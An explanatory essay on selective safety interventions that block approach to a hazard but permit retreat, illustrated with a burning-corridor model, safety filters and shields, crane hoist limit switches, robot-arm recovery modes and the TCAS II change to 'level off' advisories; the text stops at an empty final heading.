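# Safety interventions that block approach to a hazard while permitting retreat

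## Blocking some moves and stopping all of them

A safety intervention is a mechanism that overrides a person, machine or program whose next move threatens harm. Some interventions stop everything, as an emergency stop button does when it brings a whole machine to rest. Others block only the moves that lead towards the harm. For example, a limit switch on a crane hoist can prevent the operator from raising the hook any higher but still allow the operator to lower it. Control theorists and computer scientists study this more selective kind under names such as "safety filter", "shield" and "run time assurance", and have built versions for robots that learn, self-driving cars and language models that act on a user's behalf.

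An intervention that stops all moves is usually easier to build than one that blocks only some, and it is often good enough. In some situations, however, stopping causes the harm it is meant to prevent. A selective intervention can do better there, but only if its designer has correctly described where the danger lies, how it develops and what each available move leads to.

### A corridor with a fire at one end

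A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a fire in cell 5. At each step, a robot in the corridor moves back one cell, stays where it is or moves forward one cell. In cell 0, moving back has no effect. The robot is the *agent*, which means it chooses what to do. In other settings, the agent is a pilot, a motor controller or a language model that operates software. The robot's *actions* are back, stay and forward. The *state* is enough information to predict what an action will lead to. Here, the number of the robot's cell is enough as long as the fire stays in cell 5.

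*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of such mechanisms in robotics, starts from the *failure set*, the states that count as harm. In this corridor, that is cell 5; elsewhere it might be a collision, an overloaded power line or an overdrawn account. A *safe set* is a collection of states outside the failure set that the agent never has to leave. In symbols, let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the agent takes action u in state x. A set Ω is safe if it contains no failure state and there is a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to every state, such that f(x, π(x)) lies in Ω for every x in Ω. Cell 0 alone is a safe set, because the robot can stay there. The largest safe set is the *maximal safe set*, which in this corridor is cells 0 to 4.

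A *stop rule* halts the agent, or refuses all action, once a trigger condition is met. If the trigger is "the robot is next to the fire", the robot walks into cell 4, freezes and stays there, unharmed but unable to do any more work. A *selective block* removes only the actions that would leave the safe set. At cell 4 it removes "forward", so the robot can still wait, or turn round and work in the rest of the corridor. Both interventions keep the robot out of the fire, but they differ in *permissiveness*, which is how much safe behaviour they allow. A maximally permissive intervention never interferes with an agent whose own choices are safe, and the block on "forward" at cell 4 meets that standard.

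Now let the fire spread by one cell, into cell 4, during the robot's next step.

| Intervention at cell 4 | Fire stays in cell 5 | Fire takes cell 4 in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | Robot survives but can do nothing | Robot burns |
| Block on "forward" only | Robot survives and can go back | Robot burns if it chooses to stay |
| Block that models the spread | Same as the row above | Only "back" remains, and the robot survives |

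The block in the last row needs a richer description of the state, one that includes the fire's current position and its position one step later. It also has to remove "forward" in cell 3, which was harmless before. A designer could fix the stop rule too, by moving the trigger to cell 3. That leaves one fewer usable cell in the corridor, and the designer still has to know that the fire will spread by one cell and not two. So the stop rule also requires a forecast, though a cruder one. It requires only a bound on how far the danger can reach, while the block also requires a prediction of what every action leads to.

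If the fire had been about to spread to two cells, a robot in cell 4 would have ended up in the fire whether it moved forward, stayed or moved back. Such a state is *doomed*, meaning the agent has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failure.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a safe set as challenging when the unsafe region changes over time. Methods that recompute the set while the system runs typically simplify the dynamics, and so keep the system within a smaller set than the true safe set.

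### Stopping is an action too

In the corridor, the stop rule only chooses "stay" for the robot. Formal models of learning agents also commonly include "taking no action" among the actions, most often as a vector of zeros (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Like any other action, it has consequences, and whether they are acceptable depends on the state in which the agent takes it.

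Hsu and colleagues point out that in a static environment, all of a robot's collision-free positions at rest form a safe set, because the robot can avoid collisions by staying still. A car or a helicopter-like drone can also stop somewhere safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the nearest equivalent is a circle it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. Events also continue when a program refuses to act. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a language model that steers a car: if it declines to steer while the car approaches an obstacle at high speed, the refusal causes the crash.

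A stopped vehicle is still in danger, because another vehicle can hit it. Some researchers therefore guarantee only that their vehicle will not be at fault. *REFINE* (2022), a method for planning a car's path, counts a vehicle as "not-at-fault" if it is stopped, or if it never collides with anything while it moves. This is a reasonable limit on what one vehicle can guarantee, but it only defines blame and does not protect the passengers of a stopped car from being hit. A stopped vehicle can also cause harm without a collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, wrote to the makers of driverless cars about interference with first responders, and Carrier Management (2026) quotes the letter on cars that "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters". Whatever the cause in those cases, a rule that stops a vehicle in any uncertain situation could have the same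 result.

Machinery law already accounts for the risk that stopping all movement can create. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023), an emergency stop must end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger or permit certain protective movements. The regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, and it allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. For self-driving machines, a remote supervisor may stop the machine or move it to a safe position, which matters if it would otherwise stop somewhere unsafe.

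### Which way is away

In the plain corridor, "block the approach and permit the retreat" is a complete instruction, because every step back adds a cell of distance from the fire.

Suppose the only exit is beside cell 4, and the fire spreads by one cell every third step until it fills the corridor. A robot in cell 3 can move forward in the first step and leave in the second, before the fire arrives. If an intervention permits only moves away from the fire, the robot backs into the dead end and later burns there. A robot that starts in cell 0 is as far from the fire as it can get, but it cannot escape, because it needs four steps to reach cell 4 and the fire gets there in three.

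Distance was the wrong measure, so the definition of a selective block depends instead on whether the next state lies in the safe set. Under this definition, "retreat" means any action that keeps a way out open, even one that passes close to the hazard. But somebody has to specify the exit, the speed of the fire and the speed of the robot. Outside physical space, there may be no obvious distance to measure. For a shopping assistant, Pandya and colleagues measure how far the user's bank balance is above the monthly cost of living, which is the designers' decision about what counts as harm.

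### Defending the safe set

Forbidding only the actions that lead directly into the failure set can act too late, because failure may already be unavoidable from a state that has not yet failed. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing and breaks no constraint, but no driver can prevent the crash. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 100 miles per hour, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the value Hess and colleagues use in an illustration, that distance is about 200 metres. A car driving straight at the wall from any closer cannot avoid hitting it, so a block that first acts at the wall acts roughly 200 metres too late. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, make the same point with a car that heads for a cliff and has to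 slow down long before the edge.

Roboticists call a vehicle's doomed states *inevitable collision states*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines them as states from which every path the vehicle could follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. Hess and colleagues use a wider definition that includes states from which an unfavourable disturbance, such as a gust of wind, would make a collision inevitable. The number of doomed states therefore depends partly on which disturbances the designer allows for. The same problem arises outside vehicles. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a hypothetical conversation in which an assistant should specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start instead of waiting for the danger to appear.

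Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal intervention exists if the designer knows the maximal safe set. For a small model, a program can find this set by working backwards from the failure states. The intervention leaves an action unchanged if the next state lies in the set under every disturbance the model allows, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. An agent that starts inside the set then never fails, whatever it tries to do, and keeps every safe option. But the standard numerical method for finding the set handles no more than about six continuous variables, so most builders use a smaller safe set, which blocks some safe actions. As an example of the effect, Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a sufficiently safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

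### Three ways to intervene

A *safety filter* is any component that checks an agent's proposed action and, if the action would compromise future safety, replaces it with another action or policy, called the *fallback*. A *shield* is a selective block that a program computes from a model of the environment and a formal safety specification, usually for an agent that learns by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues place a shield either before or after the agent chooses an action.

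The shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, a method Krasowski and colleagues call masking. At cell 4, with the fire at rest, the list contains only "back" and "stay", so the robot cannot propose going forward. Masking requires a quick way to find a reasonably large set of safe actions in each state, because a learning agent that sees only one or two of them cannot discover which is best.

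An intervention that acts after the agent chooses checks only the proposed action and corrects it if necessary. The correction can be a random safe action, a fixed emergency action or the safe action closest to the original. If the robot in cell 4 selects a forward move, the closest safe action is to stay. This form requires less work from the designer, who needs only a test for a single action and a way to replace it. Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. All the methods kept the system safe, and outright replacement performed best on average.

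An intervention can also take control for longer than one step. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, in which a backup controller stays in charge until a specified release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe set. A latched takeover in the corridor might walk the robot to cell 0 before returning control. Such a system often needs no map of the maximal safe set. Before each step, it simulates the agent's proposed action followed by the fallback, and checks whether the fallback would still reach some small set of states already known to be safe. If the check fails, the fallback starts at once, and it will work because the previous check tested it from the current state. This assumes that the simulation is accurate. A clumsy fallback also forces the system to intervene early and often.

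In this scheme, a stop rule is a takeover whose fallback is to do nothing. Many safeguards for language models work the same way. According to Pandya and colleagues, they typically detect a dangerous output and refuse it, without specifying what should happen next.

### An agent that is already outside

These guarantees hold only if the agent starts inside the safe set. Sometimes it starts outside because somebody switched the intervention on late, a disturbance was larger than modeled, or the model was wrong.

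If the corridor is lengthened to eight cells and fire fills cells 5 to 7, a still-working robot in cell 7 has no permitted action under a block that allows only actions ending in the safe set. Even "back" leads to another burning cell. The selective block therefore acts as a stop rule and keeps the robot in the fire. *Recovery*, the return to the safe set by an agent already outside it, needs an additional rule that compares bad states with one another, for instance by the number of steps to the nearest safe cell.

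An agent cannot recover if it can no longer avoid a failure that is final, such as a crash. Other failures are reversible, as when an operator relieves an overloaded power line or a customer pays off an overdraft. An agent may also be outside the safe set its designers computed but still inside the larger true one, with a harmless way back that the filter's calculations do not cover.

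## Hoist limit switches and robot arm limits

A crane hoist winds a wire rope onto a motor-driven drum. The rope runs over pulleys at the top of the crane and down to the *hook block*, the pulleys and hook that carry the load. If the operator hoists for too long, the block hits the top of the crane, which crane operators call *two-blocking*. The drum keeps pulling, and the winch motor is often powerful enough to break the rope, according to *Dangerous crane hoist limit incidents*, a notice from the regulator WorkSafe Queensland. If the rope breaks, the block and its load fall.

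The hazard on an ordinary overhead crane is unusually simple because it stays in one place, and the hoist can reach it only by moving up and can retreat by moving down.

### The first limit leaves lowering available

An upper limit switch stops the hook before it gets that far. A common type follows the turns of the drum through a set of gears and opens an electrical contact once the drum has wound in a certain amount of rope. *MIL-HDBK-1038*, a US Navy handbook on cranes, describes an arrangement in which this contact acts on the control circuit and the operator can still run the motor in the other direction. NAVFAC's *Bridge Cranes, Overhead Electric, Under Running Trolley* (2022), a specification for cranes on US military sites, states that the switch "must allow reversing direction to back out of the limit without resetting". In the hoist maker Tractel's function test (2015), the tester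 runs the hoist into the limit and checks that upward movement stops, that the brake holds the rope and that the hoist can still move down.

So lowering stays available on these hoists, and the operator doesn't have to reset anything first. However, LEEA's *6.4.11 Hoisting and Lowering Limits*, part of a code of practice for the lifting industry, notes that reversing the hoist resets the limit in most cases but that some limits need a manual reset. The US workplace rule, eCFR's *§ 1910.179 Overhead and gantry cranes*, requires an overtravel switch "in the hoisting direction". California Department of Industrial Relations' *§4897. Hoist Limit Device* requires one that stops the hoist before the hook passes the highest point of safe travel, and neither provision mentions lowering.

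NAVFAC also restricts retreat from the upper limit, requiring a lower switch that keeps at least two turns of rope on the drum. Without this switch, the drum can unwind completely and start to wind the rope on backwards. According to LEEA's *6.5.4 Design Considerations*, the controls then work in reverse and the upper limit no longer functions. The hook therefore has a safe range of heights, and the switches block movement beyond either end while still allowing it to move back.

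Some hoists also start the retreat automatically. On one Yale model, if the block coasts past the upper limit, a second contact reverses the motor and lowers the block.

### The final limit blocks both directions

Hoists often have a second switch above the first, which the hook block operates directly by pushing a paddle or lifting a weight. NAVFAC requires this backup to cut the power to the hoist's motor, brake and controls. Springs hold the brake on unless electricity releases it, so the load stays hanging when the power is cut. The hook then can't be moved in either direction until someone resets the hoist.

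On the cranes in the Navy handbook, the hook can still be lowered, but only after someone inspects the crane for damage and then overrides the limit switch. Newer models use a key switch that springs back to normal, so an operator can't leave the bypass on. For chain hoists, NAVFAC adds that the hoist may only lower while the operator resets the final limit.

This is a stop rule behind a selective block. A second selective block in the same place would be less useful, for two reasons.

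One reason for a second switch is that the first doesn't detect the hook block directly. It tracks the block's height through gears that turn with the drum, and any fault in those gears makes the height wrong. A second switch on the same gears would share the fault, so the engineering standards summarised in Overhead Lifting's *Understanding Operational And Over Travel Upper Limit Switch Requirements For Wire Rope* require an additional limit that works independently of the drum's turns. NAVFAC also calls for separate wiring.

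The other reason is that a trip of the final limit is evidence of a fault. *MIL-HDBK-1038* requires technicians to set the first switch low enough that an empty hook at full speed won't reach the second. If the block gets there anyway, the first switch has failed or somebody has changed something, and the rope may already be damaged. Under Tractel's instructions for hoists that lift work platforms, if the hoist has only the final limit, the user lowers the platform by hand until the hoist will switch on again. If it also has an ordinary lifting limit, reaching the final limit indicates a malfunction, and the user must find out why the hoist ran past the ordinary one.

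Stopping causes little disruption here, because the brake can hold the load while someone investigates and the final limit should almost never trip. A badly designed stop can be more disruptive. IMCA's *Three crane incidents*, a safety notice from an association of marine contractors, describes a crane whose boom reached its upper limit during routine work. All the crane's functions stopped, and the system could not be reset.

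### One position and one direction

The first limit switch depends only on how high the hook is and which way the motor must turn to raise it, though the information about either can be wrong. It needs far less information than the corridor robot did once its fire began to spread, and none about the load, the operator's plans or anything else on the site.

Hoist Magazine reports a US Navy investigation into a limit switch that failed because of a loose cover. In the switch, a bar keeps nuts from spinning with a turning shaft, so they travel along it until they reach the electrical contacts. The cover held that bar in place. When the cover came loose, the nuts spun with the shaft instead of moving along it, and their position no longer matched the hook's.

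The switch can trip too late even when it reads the block's position correctly. It cuts the power, but the block coasts upwards until the brake stops it, so a collision can be unavoidable before a fast-moving block has touched anything. The US rule therefore requires tests with an empty hook at increasing speeds, up to the maximum, to find the right trip setting. An empty hook is presumably the harder case, because a load's weight would help stop the upward motion. Some hoists from R&M Materials Handling also have a switch that forces them into slow speed near the top.

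The right setting also depends on how the rope runs. If n lengths of rope share the weight of the block and the drum winds in rope at speed v, the block rises at v/n, so it rises four times as fast with one length as with four. WorkSafe Queensland's *Mobile and tower crane hoist limits* (2022) notes that a distance that prevents two-blocking with four lengths may therefore be too short after a crew rearranges the rope to use fewer. The trip point can also vary, so if the manufacturer wants the hoist to stop one metre below the pulleys and the switch can be out by a metre, the regulator suggests a setting of two metres or more.

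On a crane with a movable boom, lowering or extending the boom can also cause two-blocking. The rope has further to run while the drum stands still, which pulls the block into the boom tip. Many mobile cranes therefore have a small weight hanging on a chain from the tip. When the block lifts the weight, a switch disables hoisting, extending the boom and lowering the boom. The switch responds directly to the gap between the block and the tip, but its designer still has to identify every movement that closes the gap. In another incident in IMCA's notice, the operator meant to fold and lower the boom but extended it instead while the hook block was fully retracted, and the wire broke.

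A limit switch can also block the wrong direction. Many hoists run on three-phase electricity, and if an electrician swaps two of the three supply wires, the motor turns backwards. Bishop (2015), in *Will Limit Switches Work Properly if the Motor is Reverse Phased?*, explains why the limit switches then fail. Suppose the operator presses "down" and the hook rises. At the top, the limit switch disconnects the "up" circuit, but the motor is running on the "down" circuit, so the hook keeps rising. The switch has disabled the "up" button, which would now lower the hook, while the "down" button still raises it.

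A final limit that cuts all power to the motor still works when the supply phases are reversed, because it stops the motor whichever way it turns. But if an operator then overrode the switch and pressed "down", the block would move upwards again, so the inspection has to cover the wiring as well as the rope. R&M Materials Handling builds a separate switch into its larger hoists for "phase sequence supervision", to prevent two-blocking if somebody reverses the supply by accident. Bishop also recommends testing a newly connected hoist by pressing "up" first. If the wires are the wrong way round, the hook goes down, away from the top of the crane, and the fault is obvious.

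### Failures in Queensland

Between December 2021 and February 2022, hook blocks fell from three cranes in Queensland. WorkSafe Queensland considered all three incidents avoidable and potentially fatal. In December, a mobile crane pulled its hook block over the boom tip, and the block fell onto the crane's deck. In January, a block of about 400 kilograms fell more than 50 metres from a tower crane, punched a hole in the top of a concrete slab and bounced into an air-conditioning duct. In February, a similar block fell 100 metres from another tower crane and landed in the garden of the apartment building next door.

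The causes varied more than the outcomes. The mobile crane's limit device apparently malfunctioned, but the regulator had not established why. The January tower crane's limits worked when checked afterwards, but the rope had broken, so nobody could verify the distances at which they had tripped. They may have been set too close to the boom. The February tower crane's limits had apparently worked before the incident. Both tower crane operators were packing up with the boom at a steep angle, which makes it hard to see how much rope remains between the boom tip and the block. Both appear to have raised the boom before hoisting, whereas the regulator recommends hoisting first.

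If the January limits were too close, the crane had a working switch with the wrong specification, and a test that only checked whether the switch operated would not have revealed the error.

The regulator's 2022 alert also describes a 2019 case in which somebody had disabled both the slow-down limit and the final limit of a tower crane so that it could lift higher, because the boom was too low for the building under construction. The operator knew the limits were disabled but still could not prevent the collision. The hook block and a load of scaffold stairs fell about 40 metres and landed very close to a pedestrian and a worker. IMCA's *Dropped object due to over-ridden limit switch* (2025) describes a similar case on a ship, where a crane operator disengaged the limit to raise the hook about two metres higher.

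In both cases, people removed the limit because it prevented them from finishing work they had to do. A block that permits retreat still obstructs any job that requires going past the limit, so a crane that is too short for its building gives its users a reason to override even a perfectly placed switch. WorkSafe Queensland's remedy for insufficient height is to choose a taller crane, and it accepts temporary overrides only for rigging work, such as assembling the crane or changing its rope arrangement.

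### Why operators may not rely on the switch

Under the US rule, the upper limit switch "shall never be used as an operating control", so an operator may not hold the "up" button and rely on the switch to stop the hook. The operator must test the switch without a load at the start of every shift by moving the block into it slowly.

An inspection manager asked OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, about a crane that dropped its load after a limit switch failed. The owner had tested and maintained the crane properly, but the operator admitted having used the switch as an ordinary control several times before. OSHA (2003) replied that such an operator was in violation of the rule. It added that the unusually long sling in use that day may have encouraged the habit, since the operator had trouble clearing obstacles on the floor.

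One reason for the ban is that the safety limit is not built for regular use. LEEA's *6.4.12 Positional Limits (Working Limits)* describes separate, heavy-duty switches for production lines where the hook must stop at a set height all day. Like the safety limit, these switches reset when the hoist reverses. The other reason is redundancy. If the operator normally stops the hook by hand, two-blocking requires both a human mistake and a switch failure. An operator who always relies on the switch has only that one protection, and may not notice until it fails.

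Unlike an ideal safety filter, a limit switch will sometimes fail, so crane regulators expect the operator to behave as if it weren't there.

### Robot arms that stop outside their limits

Industrial robot arms also work within limits that the installer sets in software. These include an allowed range for each joint and flat boundaries, called safety planes, that the arm must not cross. When an arm breaks a limit, it usually stops.

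Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* distinguishes two main cases. In a *protective stop*, the controller halts the arm because the arm has come close to a limit. The motors stay powered, and once the operator has unlocked the stop, the program continues where it left off. After a safety violation, which is more serious, the arm powers off, and the operator has to restart the safety system, restore power, release the brakes and run the program from the beginning.

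Restarting a robot arm isn't enough if it has stopped on the wrong side of a position limit. Doosan Robotics' *Safety Recovery Mode* explains that after an arm has left its permitted area and powered off, the operator can neither switch its motors back on in the normal way nor use the manual controls to bring it back. Yet Hyundai Robotics' *1.10.5.1 Recovery in case of robot position violations* states that a position violation ends only when the arm moves. The violation therefore blocks the movement needed to clear it, which is the same problem the robot in the burning corridor had.

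Manufacturers provide a separate recovery mode in which a person drives the arm back within its limits. On a Hyundai arm, the operator switches to manual mode, starts the recovery, holds down an enabling switch and moves the arm until the display shows every monitored space as safe. Hyundai Robotics' *1.10.5 Recovery mode* states that position detection is disabled during recovery. Doosan Robotics' *Recovery Motion* cautions that the controller does not check for position violations in this mode, so the operator can drive a joint to its hardware limit. The operator judges the arm's position from a 3D picture on the screen.

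Other protections can remain active. According to Universal Robots' *UR30 User Manual* (2024), recovery mode on that arm disables the limits on joint position and tool orientation as well as the safety planes. But programs can't run, and the arm is limited to a speed of 250 millimetres per second and a force of 100 newtons. If it exceeds either limit, the safety system stops it again. Mecademic's *SetRecoveryMode* describes a similar mode, in which an arm may move while outside its work zone, or even while one part of it touches another, but only at much lower speeds.

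These recovery modes limit speed and force but let the operator choose the direction. Low speed and force make a mistake less harmful, and the controller can enforce them without working out which movements would bring the arm back within its limits. A hoist has only one way back, but an arm with six joints can move in many ways, and a movement that brings the tool inside one boundary may push the elbow across another. A controller could in principle allow only movements that reduce the violation, and formal rules of this kind exist for overloaded power grids.

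The stop was simple to specify because it ignored direction, but the arm still needed a way back. The Hyundai, Doosan and Universal Robots arms have a second mode that switches off the position limits, for use when the arm is already outside them. The hoist's first limit needs no such mode because it always allows lowering, and the final limit stays in force while the operator lowers the hook.

Fully restarting an arm makes it vibrate, which can be risky when the arm has stopped close to an obstacle. For this situation, Universal Robots provides another manual mode, *backdrive*, in which the operator pushes the arm clear by hand and the brakes release only in the joints that need to move.

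## Aircraft collision warnings that changed from "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

The limit switch on a hoist acts directly on the motor, so it works whether or not the operator understands it. TCAS II, the collision warning system on airliners, normally relies on the pilots to understand its instructions and carry them out. For years its most common instruction in Europe was "adjust vertical speed", which required pilots to keep their rate of climb or descent within one of several limits. Some pilots did the opposite, and the system's developers eventually replaced the instruction with "level off".

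### How TCAS II chooses a restriction

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to determine their distance and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time left before the closest approach. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for instance, have 24 seconds. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (Chludzinski, 2009) gives 25 to 30 seconds as the typical TCAS II threshold for issuing a *resolution advisory*.

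The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety, describes a resolution advisory as a range of vertical speeds the pilot should stay within to avoid the other aircraft. On the instruments, red marks the speeds to avoid and green the speeds to fly. TCAS II gives no advice about turning because it cannot track the horizontal position of other aircraft accurately enough. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that the crews don't both climb into each other's path.

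The advisories "Climb, climb" and "Descend, descend" require a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Version 7.0 of the software, which Europe required from 2000, also had a weaker advisory for an aircraft that was already climbing or descending. A voice said "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and the instruments showed a limit of 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute.

An aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet per minute gains about 1,040 feet in 25 seconds. If the pilot immediately slows the climb to 1,000 feet per minute, it gains about 420 feet in that time. If this climb still leaves enough room beneath the other aircraft, an advisory doesn't need to forbid climbing altogether. The graded advisory was therefore a selective block. It ruled out only the vertical speeds that would bring the aircraft too close together, but relied on the pilot to comply.

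The milder limits also suited the most common type of encounter. Controllers often assign aircraft to levels 1,000 feet apart, but TCAS II has no information about those assignments. If one aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned level, the software may predict a collision with an aircraft on the next level up. According to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009), most "adjust" advisories in Europe came from such encounters. A pilot who only had to slow the climb could still reach the assigned level without much delay.

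### A green band on the wrong side of zero

The "adjust" advisory made up to two-thirds of all resolution advisories, according to EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), a bulletin for pilots and controllers. Analysts reviewing recorded and reported events found up to 23 cases a year in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it.

Arino, Vallauri and colleagues (2007) describe two severe cases in *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report*, a study for EUROCONTROL. In March 2003 and February 2005, an advisory limited a climbing aircraft to 1,000 feet per minute, but the pilot increased the climb to more than 6,000. TCAS II is designed to keep aircraft 600 feet apart vertically at those altitudes. In the first case, the aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally. In the second, they were at the same altitude, and only the 1.6 nautical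 miles between them prevented a collision.

To estimate the risk, Arino and colleagues counted 15 opposite responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 that took an aircraft through its assigned altitude. That is about one in every 260,000 flight hours, based on 3.93 million hours flown. They used how close the aircraft came to estimate that such an event had roughly a 1 in 700 chance of ending in a collision. Multiplying the two figures gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or one every 15 years across Europe, which is about five times the tolerable rate for catastrophes caused by equipment. Fifteen events are too few for a precise estimate, but even a much lower one would have exceeded the tolerable rate.

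The spoken message was partly to blame, because "adjust" does not specify a direction. An earlier version of TCAS II said "Reduce climb, reduce climb", and some crews apparently missed the word "reduce" and heard an order to climb. The "adjust" wording removed the word "climb" but also removed any indication of direction.

Arino and colleagues considered the display a bigger cause than the voice. A pilot pushes the controls forward to reduce a climb and pulls them back to increase it. For most advisories, the green band lay on the side of zero that matched the required movement. Advisories that limited a climb to 2,000, 1,000 or 500 feet per minute did not follow this pattern.

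| Advisory | Position of the green band | Correct movement of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| "Climb" | Climbing speeds | Pull |
| "Descend" | Descending speeds | Push |
| "Adjust", climb limited to 0 | Descending speeds | Push |
| "Adjust", climb limited to 2,000 | Climbing speeds | Push |

A pilot who glanced at the dial and saw green among the climbing speeds could easily mistake it for an order to climb. Pilots responded the opposite way almost exclusively with the three limits above zero, and only on one type of display, the vertical speed indicator. The limit of zero came with the same spoken words but hardly ever led to the mistake, which supports the researchers' view that the position of the band mattered most.

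Even pilots who read the advisory correctly could cause trouble by following it too literally. A climb limit of 500 feet per minute allows a pilot to climb more slowly or level off. But the green band on the display also serves as a target, and some pilots treated the limit as an order to keep climbing. They held the speed shown and flew through the level their controller had assigned, which could set off a second advisory in an aircraft above or below that had been in no danger.

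### One order in place of four limits

European specialists told AeroSafety World that training alone had not worked. In December 2008 John Marksteiner, who represented the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at an international working group, asked whether a clearer explanation of the advisory and better training might make the expense of new software on every aircraft unnecessary. The European Union went ahead and required the new software, version 7.1, on new large aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015.

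Version 7.1 replaces the four limits with a single advisory, "Level off, level off". The pilot must promptly reduce the vertical speed to zero, without waiting for the next standard flight level, and hold it there until the system announces "Clear of conflict" or issues another advisory. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that this reduction is "sometimes stronger than needed" but values an instruction pilots can understand at once, because they level off on every flight.

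The "level off" instruction is close to a stop rule, but it stops only vertical movement. The aircraft keeps flying forward, as it must to stay airborne. TCAS II continues to check the encounter every second and can order a climb or descent if levelling off isn't enough.

EUROCONTROL's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014) illustrates a drawback of the simpler order. An aircraft is climbing to its assigned level of 25,000 feet while another descends towards 26,000 feet, and both crews are following their controllers' instructions correctly. Because the first aircraft is climbing at more than 2,000 feet per minute, it receives a "level off" advisory at 24,000 feet. It flies level at 24,400 feet until the other aircraft has passed above, and resumes its climb about 40 seconds after the advisory. The pilot has to depart from the controller's instruction and report this by radio.

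Arino and colleagues also report a trial with 19 airline pilots in a cockpit simulator. The pilots flew from Paris to Frankfurt and back and received up to seven advisories, some in the old form and some in the new. They responded to "level off" about as quickly and strongly as the system's designers assume, but more slowly and weakly to "adjust". When an "adjust" advisory required a slower descent, one pilot, a native English speaker, descended faster until the other pilot pointed out the mistake. Eighteen of the 19 pilots preferred the new advisory, and one had no preference.

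### Eight million simulated encounters

A simpler instruction could still have made collisions more likely in encounters where the graded limit worked well. The FAA's technical centre generated about 8.4 million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, and Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, searched them for such cases.

The technical centre based the encounters on recorded radar tracks but timed the manoeuvres to be as difficult as possible for TCAS II, and some encounters were impossible to resolve. Chludzinski counted an encounter as a near-collision if the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically at their closest approach, and compared the outcomes under versions 7.0 and 7.1. The comparison covered encounters in which both pilots obeyed, one pilot ignored the advisory, or only one aircraft had TCAS II.

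Version 7.1 also changed when the system reverses an advisory. A weakness in the earlier reversal logic contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS II had told them to climb, while the other crew obeyed a TCAS II advisory to descend. The new software can detect that one aircraft is not complying and reverse the advisory to the other. Because version 7.1 included both revisions, Chludzinski had to trace each changed outcome to one of them.

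The level-off revision prevented 60 near-collisions and caused 17. In 40 of the 60, a pilot ignored the advisory. "Level off" requires a bigger change than a graded limit, so the software could often detect sooner that the pilot wasn't responding and reverse the other aircraft's advisory. Thirteen of the 17 new near-collisions involved an aircraft without TCAS II. In these, the margin was already small, and the revision shifted the next, stronger advisory by one second. When both pilots obeyed, the revision neither prevented nor caused any near-collisions.

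These are small numbers among the roughly 275,000 encounters Chludzinski compared in the two groups where the revision mattered. The encounters were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often either outcome would occur in normal traffic. More importantly, the simulated pilots either followed an advisory perfectly or ignored it. None did the opposite, which was the mistake the revision was meant to prevent, so the evaluation tested the new order for side effects but not for its main benefit.

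"Level off" performed slightly better even among pilots who never misread anything. One reason, according to Arino and colleagues, is that version 7.0 tried to adjust the vertical speeds of the two aircraft just enough to produce the minimum vertical distance, which could leave both moving in the same vertical direction. A limit that allows as much movement as possible leaves little margin for prediction errors. In some recorded events, version 7.0 required a pilot to keep descending towards an aircraft below, only more slowly. AeroSafety World reports encounters near Boston in which the pilots responded properly to such advisories and still passed with less than the intended 350 feet between them.

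The calculated gain was modest, however. In a model of European traffic, Arino and colleagues calculated the risk of collision with TCAS II as a percentage of the risk without it. The better reversals lowered this figure from 22.0 to 20.8 per cent, and adding "level off" lowered it to 20.5. They expected a larger benefit in practice, since their model scenarios left out opposite responses as well.

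They found one situation in which losing the graded limits slightly increased the risk. When an aircraft has threats above and below it at once, the best course may be to keep climbing or descending at a particular moderate speed, and version 7.1 has fewer such speeds to choose from. Such encounters are very rare. EUROCONTROL's contractors went through six months of radar data from the Boston area to check whether levelling off early might bring an aircraft into the path of a third one. In 15 events with other traffic nearby, the new advisory would have changed the outcome, but it would not have interfered with another aircraft in any of them.

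A later study for EUROCONTROL, reported by Flight International, put the combined risk from misread advisories and missing reversals at one mid-air collision in Europe every three years. With version 7.1 on every aircraft, the estimated interval rose to 12 years. If the earlier estimate of one collision every 15 years is right, the misread advisories accounted for about a fifth of the original risk.

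### Pilots who go past level

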